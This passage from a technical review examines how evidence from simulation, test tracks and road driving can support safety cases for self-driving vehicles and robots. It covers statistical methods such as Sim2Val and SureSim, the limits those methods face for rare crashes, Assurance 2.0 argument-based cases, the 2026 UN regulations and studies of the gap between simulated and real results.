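With β = 1, this is the prediction-powered estimate. The best β depends on how closely the real and simulated results vary together. With n pairs, k extra simulations and a correlation of ρ between real and simulated results, the variance of the best estimate is:

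variance = (variance of one real result ÷ n) × (1 − ρ² × k ÷ (k + n))

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance from real tests alone. For the 100 pairs and 2,000 extra simulations, a correlation of 0.9 gives:

1 − 0.81 × 2,000 ÷ 2,100 ≈ 0.23

The variance is 23% of what it would be without simulation, so the 100 pairs are as informative as about 437 real tests. This table repeats the calculation for weaker simulators, assuming that real and simulated results vary by the same amount.

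| Correlation | Real tests that 100 pairs are worth, with the best β | With β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 437 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 188 | 154 |
| 0.5 | 131 | 95 |
| 0.3 | 109 | 69 |
| 0 | 100 | 49 |

With β = 1, a poor simulator is worse than none, because its errors add to the variation in the real results. Choosing the best β avoids this in theory, but engineers have to estimate β from the same few pairs. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed results, estimating β adds error of its own. Simulation helps only when the correlation and the number of samples are both large enough, and with a correlation of zero the adjusted estimate is always worse than the plain average.

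Both methods need the pairs and the extra simulations to come from the same mix of situations as real service. They also estimate only the quantity that engineers measure in the pairs, so a more precise estimate of average stopping distance does not give the number of crashes per mile.

### Sim2Val and the 138 intersections

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied control variates to real driving in *Sim2Val*. Most of them work at NVIDIA, whose simulator reconstructs a recorded drive so the driving software can drive it again. The simulator can generate camera views from positions the car never occupied. Each recorded drive therefore provides a pair of real and simulated results without anyone having to stage the drive.

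They collected 138 pairs at intersections and 75 on curved roads, and measured how close the car came to another vehicle and how far it strayed from the centre of its lane.

| Situation and measure | Pairs | Extra simulations | Reduction in variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | 138 | 781 | 82.9% |
| Intersections, distance from lane centre | 138 | 781 | 81.7% |
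| Curved roads, distance to nearest vehicle | 75 | 423 | 69.5% |
| Curved roads, distance from lane centre | 75 | 423 | 74.3% |

For the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, real tests alone would have needed 807 samples to match the precision of the 138 pairs. The correlation was 0.995, about as good as a simulator can get. Even a perfect simulator could have reduced the variance by only 85%, because 781 extra simulations still leave some chance variation. More simulations would have reduced the variance further.

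This correlation is impressive, but part of it probably comes from the study's design. The simulator replays a recorded scene, so the other vehicles start in the same places in both members of a pair. The measures are also averages over ordinary driving. A car can keep a comfortable average distance from other vehicles and still occasionally hit one, so these results are not evidence that the simulator would predict crashes equally well.

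For measures with a lower correlation, Luo and colleagues set aside some of the pairs and train a small neural network on them to predict the real result from the simulated results and features of the situation. The network's prediction then replaces the simulated result in the control-variate estimate. The remaining pairs must be kept out of training, because otherwise the network would appear more accurate than it is.

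A test of the learned map on nuPlan, a public driving dataset, used a quick simulation to predict the results of a slower, more realistic one. Both simulations measured how often the car came within a second of a collision. At intersections, their results for this measure had a correlation of only 0.43, much lower than for the average distances in the NVIDIA data. Across this measure and one other, the plain method reduced the variance by up to 22% and the learned map by up to 35%, using 565 pairs of quick and slow simulations and 1,320 extra quick ones.

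The map can also learn from other types of situation, which leaves all the pairs available for the estimate. When it has to learn from the pairs, the gain may be small. In a test with a four-legged robot, the simulator barely predicted how accurately the real robot would follow speed commands (correlation 0.07). Training the map on 50 of the 200 pairs raised the correlation to 0.62.

Luo and colleagues say that achieving the same precision without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. But the variance fell by only about 6%, and about 6% more real tests would have achieved the same reduction. The 38% appears to come from comparing 200 real tests with 145 pairs, without counting the 50 pairs used to train the map.

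### SureSim and the case where simulation did not help

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the prediction-powered estimate, in a method they call SureSim, to a robot arm that picks up objects. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a three-dimensional model of each from a photograph. They scored every attempt from 0, for not grasping the object, to 1, for putting it in the right place.

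Repeated attempts by the same robot can end differently, which weakens the correlation between real and simulated results. To reduce this effect, one study matched each real attempt with the average of 20 simulated attempts from slightly different starting positions. It used 60 of these pairs and compared the resulting confidence intervals with those from real trials alone.

| Software and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
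| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained from scratch on a single object, five positions | 0.72 | More than 25% |
| General-purpose model π0, four positions | 0.59 | More than 20% |
| General-purpose model π0, three positions | −0.05 | None |

In the first case, 700 extra simulations reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Beyond a certain point, more simulations made little difference because the 60 real trials limited how well the researchers could measure the reality gap.

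The last two rows describe the same robot, software and simulator. The only difference is that one row leaves out a starting position that was difficult both in reality and in simulation. The simulator correctly showed that this position was harder than the other three, but could not predict which attempts would fail at those easier positions. The correlation therefore depends on the mix of situations tested as well as on the simulator. If a vehicle's simulator correctly shows that night is harder than day, its overall correlation may be high even though it cannot predict which night-time encounters will go wrong.

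If the situations are random draws from the right distribution, SureSim guarantees that its confidence intervals contain the true average at least as often as stated, for any number of trials. Sim2Val has no such guarantee. Badithela and colleagues point out that it estimates the variance from the pairs, and with few pairs this estimate can be too low. When they tested Sim2Val by treating one simulator as "real", adding simulations sometimes made its intervals contain the true value less often. The intervals also narrow as simulations are added, which an engineer could mistake for progress.

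SureSim's experiments only approximately meet the condition for the guarantee. The extra simulated objects came from online collections rather than scans of further real objects, because no suitable collection of matching real and virtual objects exists. The 120 real objects represented the full range of objects the robot might meet. If the online objects are easier to grasp than the real ones, the simulated average will be too high, and the pairs will not correct it.

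### Follow-up studies in 2026

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, checked prediction-powered estimates against a much larger number of real trials. A robot arm had to grasp an E-shaped block. For each of two software models, they ran three separate sets of 20 pairs of real and simulated trials, 1,000 extra simulations, and 300 further real trials as a reference.

| Software | Success rate from 20 real trials, three sets | Corrected with simulation | 300 real trials |
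| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

With the correction, the standard deviation of the three estimates fell from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points for π0.5 and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π0, although three sets are very few for measuring a spread. The largest errors also became smaller, but the corrected estimates are not clearly closer to the true value on average. For π0.5, they average 69.0%, compared with 68.3% from the real trials alone, and both averages are above the reference.

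Many companies have simulations and old test logs that do not match their latest real tests one to one. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for this match. Its method trains a network on data from other places, software versions or simulators to predict the result of a real test from a description of the situation. The average prediction over many situations then replaces the simulated average, and real tests correct this average as before.

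In one study, Luo and colleagues used American results and 86,848 extra German scenes to assess a driving planner in Germany, which reduced the variance of the estimate by 15–20%. In another, they used results from five earlier versions of a planner to assess the sixth and reduced the variance by 38.4%, although this study used a full simulation in place of real-world results. These reductions are smaller than Sim2Val's best, but the data are much easier to obtain. Luo and colleagues stress that the situations in the final estimate must still come from the place where the vehicle will operate, and that data from elsewhere can only improve the prediction.

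*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a different method that also needs no pairs. Before each real trial, the method uses a collection of simulators to bet on whether the result will be above or below the average so far. The size of the bet becomes the trial's weight in the final average. A simulator can therefore be useful without being realistic, as long as it helps predict the direction of the result. The weighted average is more accurate than a plain one only if the weights reduce variance by more than the bias they introduce.

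### The limit for rare harm

All of these experiments measured things that happen often, such as a failed grasp or the distance to another car. A safety case also needs rates for harm that almost never happens. Suppose engineers run n pairs and the simulator never misses a real failure. By the zero-failure rule, the rate of missed failures could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 pairs this is:

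3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.003 missed failures per test

Comparing 1,000 simulated tests with their real counterparts cannot support a claim of at most one failure in a million tests. That would take about 3 million such pairs, and every pair includes a real test. If the 1,000 real tests all passed, they would support the same limit of 0.003 on the probability of failure without a simulator.

The usual formulas can hide this problem. Suppose engineers run 10 million extra simulations and see five failures, a rate of 0.0000005, while their 1,000 pairs of real and simulated tests contain no failures. The real and simulated results then match in every pair, so the correction and its measured variance are both zero. A confidence interval from the variance formula would allow only for chance variation in the 10 million simulations and would be very narrow, even though the real failure rate could be 0.003,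 or 6,000 times the estimate.

Zhao and colleagues likewise warn that when failures are very rare, a small real sample will usually contain none, so a simulator that also misses them will pass the check. They add that a simulated failure that never happens on the road may be tolerable, but a simulator that misses a real hazard could be catastrophic. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) found a related problem with a method that uses machine learning to choose which cases to check. On a dataset of rare events, the method's confidence intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have.

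Even if engineers had enough failures to measure the correlation between simulated and real results, simulation could replace only a limited share of real tests. With a correlation of 0.9, unlimited simulation reduces the number of real tests needed by 81%. Reducing it a thousandfold would require a correlation of about 0.9995. Simulation can considerably shrink a programme of real tests that is already feasible, but the programme that the strict view requires for deaths is not.

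Luo and colleagues describe the kind of estimate Sim2Val produces as only one part of validating a system, and say that measuring extreme outcomes and testing known types of failure are also critical. Their analysis covers average performance and assumes that all the tests are drawn at random from real service, but companies often collect data from interesting or dangerous situations.

### Proposed ways round the limit

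One proposal is to choose the pairs by importance sampling. In the delivery example, engineers could run all 1,000 pairs with pedestrians who step out from behind a van, perhaps using dummies on a test track. If the simulator misses no failures, the limit of 0.003 applies to each step-out. With five step-outs per 1,000 miles, this is:

0.003 × 0.005 = 0.000015 missed failures per mile, or 15 per million miles

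If the 1,000 pairs had come from random encounters, the limit would have been 1,500 per million miles. The hundredfold improvement depends on the side claim that the simulator misses failures only in step-outs. Without evidence for that claim, the other 99% of encounters need their own pairs, and 1,000 more pairs there would still leave a limit of almost 1,500 per million miles. Importance sampling helps most when engineers already know where the simulator is likely to be wrong.

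Badithela and colleagues suggest adapting the tests as results come in, with more real trials wherever the gap between simulation and reality turns out to be large. *Combining Control Variates and Likelihood Ratios for Variance Reduction in Simulation* (2026) offers some of the mathematics. Its algorithm finds the best control-variate adjustment for the current choice of test cases, revises that choice based on the variation still unexplained, and repeats the two steps. But the algorithm works within simulation, where engineers can generate any case they like. They can stage far fewer cases on a test track, and a staged pedestrian may not behave like a real one.

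Both groups led by Luo also propose estimating something other than the average, such as the average of the worst 1% of outcomes. This would be closer to what a safety case needs than an average distance, but only one pair in 100 would contribute to it, so data would again be scarce. Another option is to count near misses, as Zhao and colleagues do in their example, but this does not establish how well near misses predict crashes. The betting method does not help with rare failures either, because it reports a weighted average of real results, which is zero if no real trial fails, whatever the weights.

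Zhao and colleagues conclude that comparing simulated and real results can show that a simulator is wrong but cannot by itself prove that it is right. They would add evidence about the quality of its physical models and development, which is also required under official rules on simulator credibility. An assessor could then start conservative Bayesian inference from a degree of belief that the real failure rate is no worse than the simulated one. They leave the details to future work, and the assessor would again have to defend a number that the paired tests cannot supply.

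## The view that the results should stay separate and be weighed by argument

Driving in service, conservative Bayesian inference and paired tests can all produce a failure rate, but all three have too little evidence when the harm is rare. Some safety engineers doubt that a single rate is the right goal. An assessor has to decide whether a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use, and several separate findings may be enough for that decision even if they can't be converted into one figure.

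Each environment provides evidence on a different question. For the delivery vehicle, simulation can show what happens when a child runs out from behind a van, and street trials can show how often harm occurs. A good result on one question cannot make up for a bad result on another. If the vehicle hits a wheelchair user in every simulated crossing, 10,000 street miles without an incident do not offset that failure when it met no wheelchair users along the way. A weighted average would still count those miles in its favour.

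Assumptions can also be hard to see in a formula. The 2% claim for two cameras, for example, was based on the unstated assumption that they were independent. In an explicit argument, independence would be a side claim that a reviewer could challenge directly.

Attempts to calculate confidence for a whole safety case have a poor record. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, describe a study in which Graydon and Holloway altered the examples published with 12 methods and found that all 12 could give implausible results. Simply multiplying confidences can also give an implausibly low result. Suppose every claim in a case rests on three smaller claims and a side claim, and an assessor is 99% confident in each piece of evidence at the bottom. The product is 96% one level up, 85% at the second level, 53% at the third and under 8% at the fourth, even though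 the case then contains 256 pieces of good evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that no single measurement can capture confidence in a safety case. In their method, Assurance 2.0, assessors ask whether the evidence and reasoning support the top claim, whether the developers have looked hard for reasons to doubt it, and whether the remaining doubts are tolerable. They allow multiplication of this kind only after the reasoning has passed inspection, and mainly to find the weak parts of a case. They expect this order to avoid the faults that Graydon and Holloway found, though they had not yet tried it on the same examples.

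### Side claims and two levels of evidence

In Assurance 2.0, each step of an argument should be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims and the side claim are all true, the claim above them must be true. Test results alone seldom guarantee the claim above them, so the side claim has to state whatever else is needed. When engineers do not yet know what that is, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using "something missing here" as a placeholder side claim. Nothing supports the placeholder, so the case remains incomplete until somebody replaces it with a proper reason.

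The method also separates what a test measured from what the measurement means. For example, "The software found 980 of the 1,000 pedestrians in these photographs" is a claim about something measured. Moving from that to a claim about something useful, such as "The camera detects pedestrians reliably enough for this town", requires a side claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from the Second World War to show why it matters how evidence was collected. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat, and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. Because the count included only aircraft that had survived, it showed where an aircraft could take damage and still fly home, not where it most needed armour. Aircraft with heavy engine damage had not come back, so the statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting the armour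 where there were no holes. A disengagement log similarly omits dangers that neither the system nor the driver noticed.

Side claims can also justify simplifications known to be false, such as treating every pedestrian in a simulator as a rigid cylinder. *Understanding* (2026), which compares Assurance 2.0 with work in the philosophy of knowledge, recommends making these useful falsehoods more explicit.

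### Weighing a piece of evidence

An assessor may be confident in a claim because of the evidence, or may have believed it all along. To tell the difference, Assurance 2.0 uses confirmation measures, which philosophers developed to express how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Kemeny and Oppenheim proposed this one in 1952:

weight = [P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] ÷ [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

Here P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true, and P(E | not C) is its probability if the claim is false. The weight is 1 if the evidence could appear only when the claim is true, 0 if it is equally likely either way, and negative if it counts against the claim.

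Suppose the claim is that the delivery vehicle stops in time for people who step out from behind parked vans. The table uses invented probabilities to compare two pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Weight | Belief before | Belief after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The vehicle passes 50 simulated crossings in clear view | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 95% | 97% |
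| On a test track, it stops 50 times for a dummy that slides out from behind a van | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 50% | 95% |

An assessor who looked only at the final belief would slightly prefer the first row, although the simulated crossings added almost nothing to that belief. The weights show that the track test is much better evidence, because a vehicle that could not stop in time would probably have failed it.

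Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of evidence with zero weight. Engineers thoroughly checked a program that judges whether test results are correct, but they did so against the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed. The check would have gone just as well whether or not the program can judge results against the new requirements, so it is no evidence that the program can.

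Assessors can often use estimates such as "low" and "high" instead of exact numbers. Making these estimates is useful mainly because assessors have to ask how an unsafe vehicle would have performed in the same test.

The same reasoning explains why it helps to have evidence from several environments, even if nobody adds the results together. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident in a claim after 10,000 clean simulated runs (E1). A further result (E2) changes that confidence by the factor:

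P(E2 | C and E1) ÷ P(E2 | E1)

If the assessor already thinks another 10,000 clean runs are 99% likely, those runs can raise confidence in the claim from 70% to at most 0.70 ÷ 0.99, or about 71%. The result of a track test is harder to predict. If the assessor gives the vehicle an 80% chance of passing, but a 98% chance if the claim is true, a pass raises confidence to 0.70 × 0.98 ÷ 0.80, or about 86%.

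### Defeaters of defeaters

A defeater is itself a claim, so it may be wrong, and someone can attach a second defeater to it. In their report on defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues describe an electrician who has installed a light. The case that the light is in order rests on the bulb, the switch and the wiring, with a side claim that these are the only things to check. A reviewer objects that the light may work today but fail soon, because any of the three parts could wear out.

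The electrician answers with a second-level defeater, that the bulb is an LED and will last for years. This removes the worry about the bulb, but nobody has examined the switch or the wiring, so the reviewer's objection is still open and the claim that the light is in order is still unsupported. The sensible response is to rewrite the claim to cover the next few years and then find evidence for it.

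A second-level defeater has to raise a new point. If the reviewer's objection is "the light is faulty", replying "the light is not faulty" only repeats the original claim.

Assurance 2.0 lets a claim be true, false or unsupported, because an undercutting defeater does not show that a claim is false. A claim counts as false only if direct evidence, such as a failed test, contradicts it or somebody establishes its exact opposite.

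### Doubts that remain

No amount of investigation settles every doubt. Engineers may design a system to survive two simultaneous faults, with good evidence that three never occur together, but a third fault is always possible. Bloomfield and Rushby would have them estimate the risk from each such doubt (its likelihood multiplied by the harm it could cause) and put it in one of three classes:

- A *significant* doubt is above the threshold for concern on its own, so the engineers have to remove or reduce it.
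- A *minor* doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together could exceed it. Ten might be acceptable and 100 not.
- A *negligible* doubt is so small that even many of the same kind stay below the threshold.

They give the vision system of a self-driving car as an example of how small risks add up. Each cause of misreading a scene may be very rare, but there can be so many causes that the system fails quite often. Anyone who accepts minor doubts therefore has to keep count of them. The classes also depend on rough estimates of likelihood and harm, so even this approach needs some numbers.

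### "The simulator's pass rate is not a rate per mile"

Suppose the engineers claim that the delivery vehicle will have at most one collision with a pedestrian per million miles, and their evidence is a simulation report in which it completed 980 of 1,000 staged encounters without breaking a rule. If a reviewer attaches a defeater to the step from the report to the claim, objecting that the simulator's pass rate is not a rate per mile, the claim becomes unsupported.

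The engineers first separate the test result from what it implies about the collision rate. Nobody disputes that the vehicle passed 980 of 1,000 runs in this simulator. The engineers then ask how likely that result would be if the vehicle actually had 50 collisions per million miles. It would be about as likely as before, because they picked the encounters for their difficulty, without regard to how often each one occurs. The report therefore provides almost no evidence about the collision rate.

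One engineer tries to refute the defeater with a second-level defeater. The engineer argues that it should be possible to convert the results by reweighting, because observers have counted how often each type of encounter occurs in the town.

| Situation | Simulated runs | Failures | Encounters per 1,000 miles | Failures per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian crosses by day | 400 | 0 | 395 | 0 |
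| Pedestrian crosses at night | 300 | 2 | 100 | 667 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 300 | 18 | 5 | 300 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 500 | 967 |

The result is now in the right unit, but it is nearly a thousand times higher than the claim. It probably overstates the danger, since a vehicle can break a rule without hitting anyone, but the engineers do not know by how much. The row with no failures is also a problem because, by the zero-failure rule, its 400 runs are compatible with a failure probability of up to 3 ÷ 400 per daytime crossing, or about 3,000 failures per million miles. More runs would lower that limit, but only for the simulated vehicle.

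The attempt to refute the defeater has failed, so the engineers have to change the case. They withdraw the claim about collisions per million miles and narrow the stated use to a trial at walking pace, with an operator beside the vehicle who can stop it. Each kind of evidence now supports a claim of its own:

- In simulation, the vehicle at walking pace completes all 1,000 encounters, which supports the claim that it can handle every situation in the hazard analysis.
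- On a test track, braking distances match the simulated ones closely, and the operator can stop the vehicle within half a metre.
- In the trial itself, the engineers will record every encounter and every stop, which will give them their first real figures per mile.

The side claim connecting these to the top claim is that together they deal with all the important hazards of the trial. The reviewer challenges this too, because the hazard analysis may have missed something. The engineers cannot rule that out, but they argue that a collision at walking pace, with an operator present, would rarely be serious. They record the possibility of a missed hazard as a minor residual doubt. In unsupervised service at 20 km/h the same doubt would be significant, and they would have to reopen it.

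The first defeater stays in the file, marked as addressed, with a note on why the engineers dropped the original claim. Anyone who later wants to remove the operator will find it. The engineers made a sound case for a trial by claiming less, but they still do not know how many pedestrians the vehicle would hit without the operator.

### A framework for a whole self-driving vehicle

A complete vehicle needs many such steps, and it is easy to leave one out. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Warwick and the British driving-software company Wayve, lists them systematically. Its top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It restates this as the more concrete claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, with a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct.

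Below this, the case covers setting requirements, testing, and monitoring after release. Chen and colleagues divide these into 15 stages, such as designing test cases and handling incidents. For each stage, they ask about six factors: people, tools, methods, documents and data, organisation, and measurements. They therefore have 90 places to look for missing evidence or a defeater. Reports from monitoring also lead to new requirements and tests.

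The framework keeps evidence from testing and service in separate branches, but sorts it by stage of work rather than by what each result can prove. It would help a reviewer notice that nobody had checked which version of the simulator the testers used, but would not help much in deciding whether a 98% pass rate is good enough. Chen and colleagues themselves list measuring confidence and managing residual doubts among the weaknesses of Assurance 2.0. Their aim of a complete set of arguments is also ambitious, since a checklist of stages cannot guarantee that the hazard analysis has found every hazard.

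### What regulators chose in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules were issued as two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, so that countries with different approval systems can use them. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, record safety data in the vehicle, and monitor and report its performance in service.

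Under the *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, manufacturers must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and document a safety case showing that it can perform the whole driving task safely. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, notes that it does not prescribe a single performance metric. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, similarly explained in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session notes published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

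Assessors can also run their own tests. The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) suggests that they may choose scenarios based on the claims in the safety case and run them in simulation if the simulator is suitable. An assessor could therefore test the weakest side claim, much as a reviewer would challenge it with a defeater.

Neither UNECE's summary nor the session notes mention a rule for combining results from simulation, tracks and roads. A summary could omit one, but a fixed formula would be surprising in rules that depend so little on pass marks. The regulators seem to have left the weighing to the people who write and assess the safety case.

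The rules are more demanding about the simulator itself, and manufacturers have to show that their virtual tools meet strict credibility criteria. A *credibility assessment* is a documented judgement of whether a simulation toolchain is good enough for a stated use. An earlier UN regulation on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, already has an annex of principles for assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains.

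*Qualification of virtual test environments*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026), now gives manufacturers and assessors a common way to do this. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which needs less agreement than a full ISO standard. It covers both open-loop tests, in which the driving software responds to a fixed input such as a recording, and closed-loop tests, in which the software's actions change what happens next.

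According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the scheme assesses how well the simulation performs, how its developers built it, and how engineers use it. A manufacturer can submit the result as evidence under Regulation No. 185, but must still meet the regulation's own requirements. The project's co-leader, Siddartha Khastgir of Warwick, is also one of Chen's co-authors, and Wayve contributed to both projects, so some of the people designing these methods will also use them.

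The ISO document does not cover how to combine results about a vehicle, because its scope excludes evaluating the driving system's performance. The scope also excludes validating individual models, such as a model of one sensor. In the delivery example, qualifying the simulator would answer a reviewer's objection that the simulation was unrealistic. The result would still be 980 passes out of 1,000, and the defeater about miles would be as strong as before.

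### How much risk remains, and who decides

Critics can fairly object that a regulator may still not know how dangerous a vehicle is after reading a well-argued case. A case with every defeater answered and three minor doubts on file could describe a vehicle that injures one person per million miles or one that injures five. Regulators also can't easily use such cases to compare two manufacturers. Developers usually write the case and want it to succeed, and readers may be inclined to agree with a long, orderly argument.

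Gohar and colleagues report that superficial arguments and "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look more rigorous than it is, often undermine the evaluation of safety cases. They also warn that people can manipulate numerical confidence measures to give the same false impression. An optimistic engineer can choose a high θ in conservative Bayesian inference as easily as write a weak side claim, but the side claim at least gives a reason that others can challenge. Gohar and colleagues want engineers to record why they raised or dismissed each defeater, how serious it could be, and what they assumed, so that a reviewer can check the dismissals.

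Bloomfield and Rushby add two safeguards. First, a separate team can build a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. This team has the easier task because it needs only one strong defeater. Second, the assessor signs a final "sentencing statement" that explains the decision, the doubts explored, and what evidence would have disproved the claim. These safeguards make it harder to reach a favourable judgement carelessly, but they still depend on honest people with time to look. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this when they discuss the Boeing 737 Max, which crashed twice because of design faults. They believe that Boeing had not followed established safety requirements, that its regulator's oversight was weak, and that no method of this kind works without a genuine safety culture.

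The same concern about who does the judging applies to the UN rules. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements for the competence of approval authorities would also apply to countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. According to UNECE, the United Kingdom answered that they would apply only to the authority granting the approval. Much may therefore depend on how critically one country's assessors read the safety case.

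As for the amount of risk, keeping the results separate does not rule out numbers. A case can include a claimed failure rate wherever a sound theory and enough data support it, as with Waymo's injury crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby also show how to turn confidence in a case into a prediction. If c is the assessor's confidence that a system has no dangerous faults, and f is its chance of failure per demand if it does have them, then:

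chance of surviving n demands = c + (1 − c) × (1 − f)^n

The first term does not shrink as n grows, so 90% confidence that there are no dangerous faults gives at least a 90% chance that the system never fails critically. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the 90% to come from an overall human judgement, because calculations that multiply confidence up the tree rarely reach it. Like Rushby's simpler formula, this helps little with a camera that has already missed pedestrians, because c is then zero. They also warn that it may be impossible to construct a safety case for a machine-learned system after the system is built, because such systems lack the designed structure that could provide reasons for trusting them.

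## Whether simulated failures and near misses predict real crashes

All four views depend on how well simulated failures and near misses predict real crashes. Supporters of real operation count neither, which wastes good evidence if both predict crashes well. In conservative Bayesian inference, simulated driving without failures can raise the prior confidence θ, but only if success in simulation makes success on the road more likely. Paired tests reduce the need for real testing only to the extent that simulated and real results are correlated. Engineers who weigh the results by argument need a side claim that a vehicle that passes in simulation will probably pass on the road.

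### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) screened 4,195 publications for *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* and found 235 studies that measure the reality gap in automated driving tests or try to reduce it.

| Aim of the study | Number of studies |
| --- | --- |
| Only to measure the gap | 56 |
| Only to reduce it | 103 |
| Both | 76 |

132 studies measure the gap and 179 try to reduce it. Their measurements fall into four main groups: what the sensors pick up (107 studies), how the vehicle drives (96), how it responds physically to steering and braking (37), and safety outcomes such as collisions (34). Only 61 studies report metrics from more than one group, and three cover all four.

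A flaw in a simulator affects a test result through a chain of causes. An unrealistic image may change what the software detects, which may change how the vehicle drives, which may turn a pass into a failure. The effect can stop at any point in this chain. A more realistic image may make no difference to the driving, while a small timing error can change the result if the vehicle brakes at the last moment. Comparing images alone can't show whether a flaw will change the result. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues add that even a study with several kinds of metric may not have traced the whole chain, and they did not count how many studies had.

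They covered only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so companies may know more about their own simulators than these studies show.

### False confidence and false alarms

A simulator can be wrong about a test in two ways.

| | Vehicle fails in reality | Vehicle passes in reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle fails in simulation | Correct warning | False alarm |
| Vehicle passes in simulation | False confidence | Correct pass |

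False confidence arises when driving in the simulator is easier than in reality, for example because simulated pedestrians always stand out clearly from the background. It can put a dangerous vehicle on the road. A false alarm is less dangerous, but engineers waste time looking for a fault that exists only in the simulator and may reject a good vehicle.

An overall agreement rate between simulated and real tests doesn't show how well the simulator predicts failures. If a vehicle fails 1% of its real tests and the simulator passes it every time, the simulator agrees with the real results in 99% of tests but misses every failure.

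### The same tests in simulation and with a real vehicle

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran the same tests in a simulator and with a full-size car. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated in the road and then walked on. The tests varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated.

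The researchers built a detailed virtual copy of a test site in Concord, California. Software sampled many versions of the crossing and sorted them into safe and unsafe. The researchers then repeated representative cases on the real site with a pedestrian dummy, which the car hit in at least one run.

Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, and the simulation gave false confidence in the other 6.7%, which were unsafe there. Cases that were unsafe in simulation were therefore about nine times as likely to be unsafe on the track as cases that were safe in simulation, so this simulator was useful for choosing which tests to run on the track.

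It would be much less useful for estimating a failure rate. Suppose the same percentages applied in service, and the vehicle failed in 1% of simulated encounters. The real failure rate would be:

0.01 × 0.625 + 0.99 × 0.067 ≈ 0.073

The vehicle would fail in about 7% of real encounters instead of 1%, and it would have passed 91% of those failed encounters in simulation. The 6.7% rate of false confidence would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, where few pedestrians stop in front of a turning car. But because the vehicle passes so many simulated encounters, even a small rate can account for most of the real failures.

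The percentages are also uncertain, because they could come from counts as small as 5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15. If they do, the true rate of false confidence could be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence.

A study with a model car helps explain where such differences come from. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran hundreds of tests on indoor tracks a few metres across. The car had to keep to its lane and avoid obstacles, using a camera or a depth sensor. They tested two kinds of driving software in four ways:

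- Everything was simulated.
- The real car moved around the track, but its software received simulated images.
- The real car used its own sensors, and a computer added virtual obstacles to what they recorded.
- Everything was real.

The full simulation varied less than reality because its car moved too perfectly. Putting the real car on the track fixed much of this, but the simulated images still led to different behaviour. Differences in the software's visual input mattered more than differences in the car's motion. Adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data reproduced the real failures best.

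This suggests a way to test the delivery vehicle without putting anyone at risk. Engineers could add a virtual wheelchair user to real camera pictures and see whether the vehicle stops. Because the wheelchair would be drawn by a computer, the test could not show that the camera recognises real ones.

The earlier *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared a small car with its virtual copy and also found serious differences, even though the copy was faithful. But it identified some tests that engineers could skip on the real car, either because the simulated results carried over or because the software's uncertainty in simulation helped to predict the real results. Neither study shows that the same would hold for a full-size vehicle in traffic.

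### When simulators disagree with each other

Simulators that closely match reality should also give results similar to one another's. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) compared two simulators used in the car industry, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, by running the same tests of a driver-assistance system in both. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the same system can get different results in different simulators.

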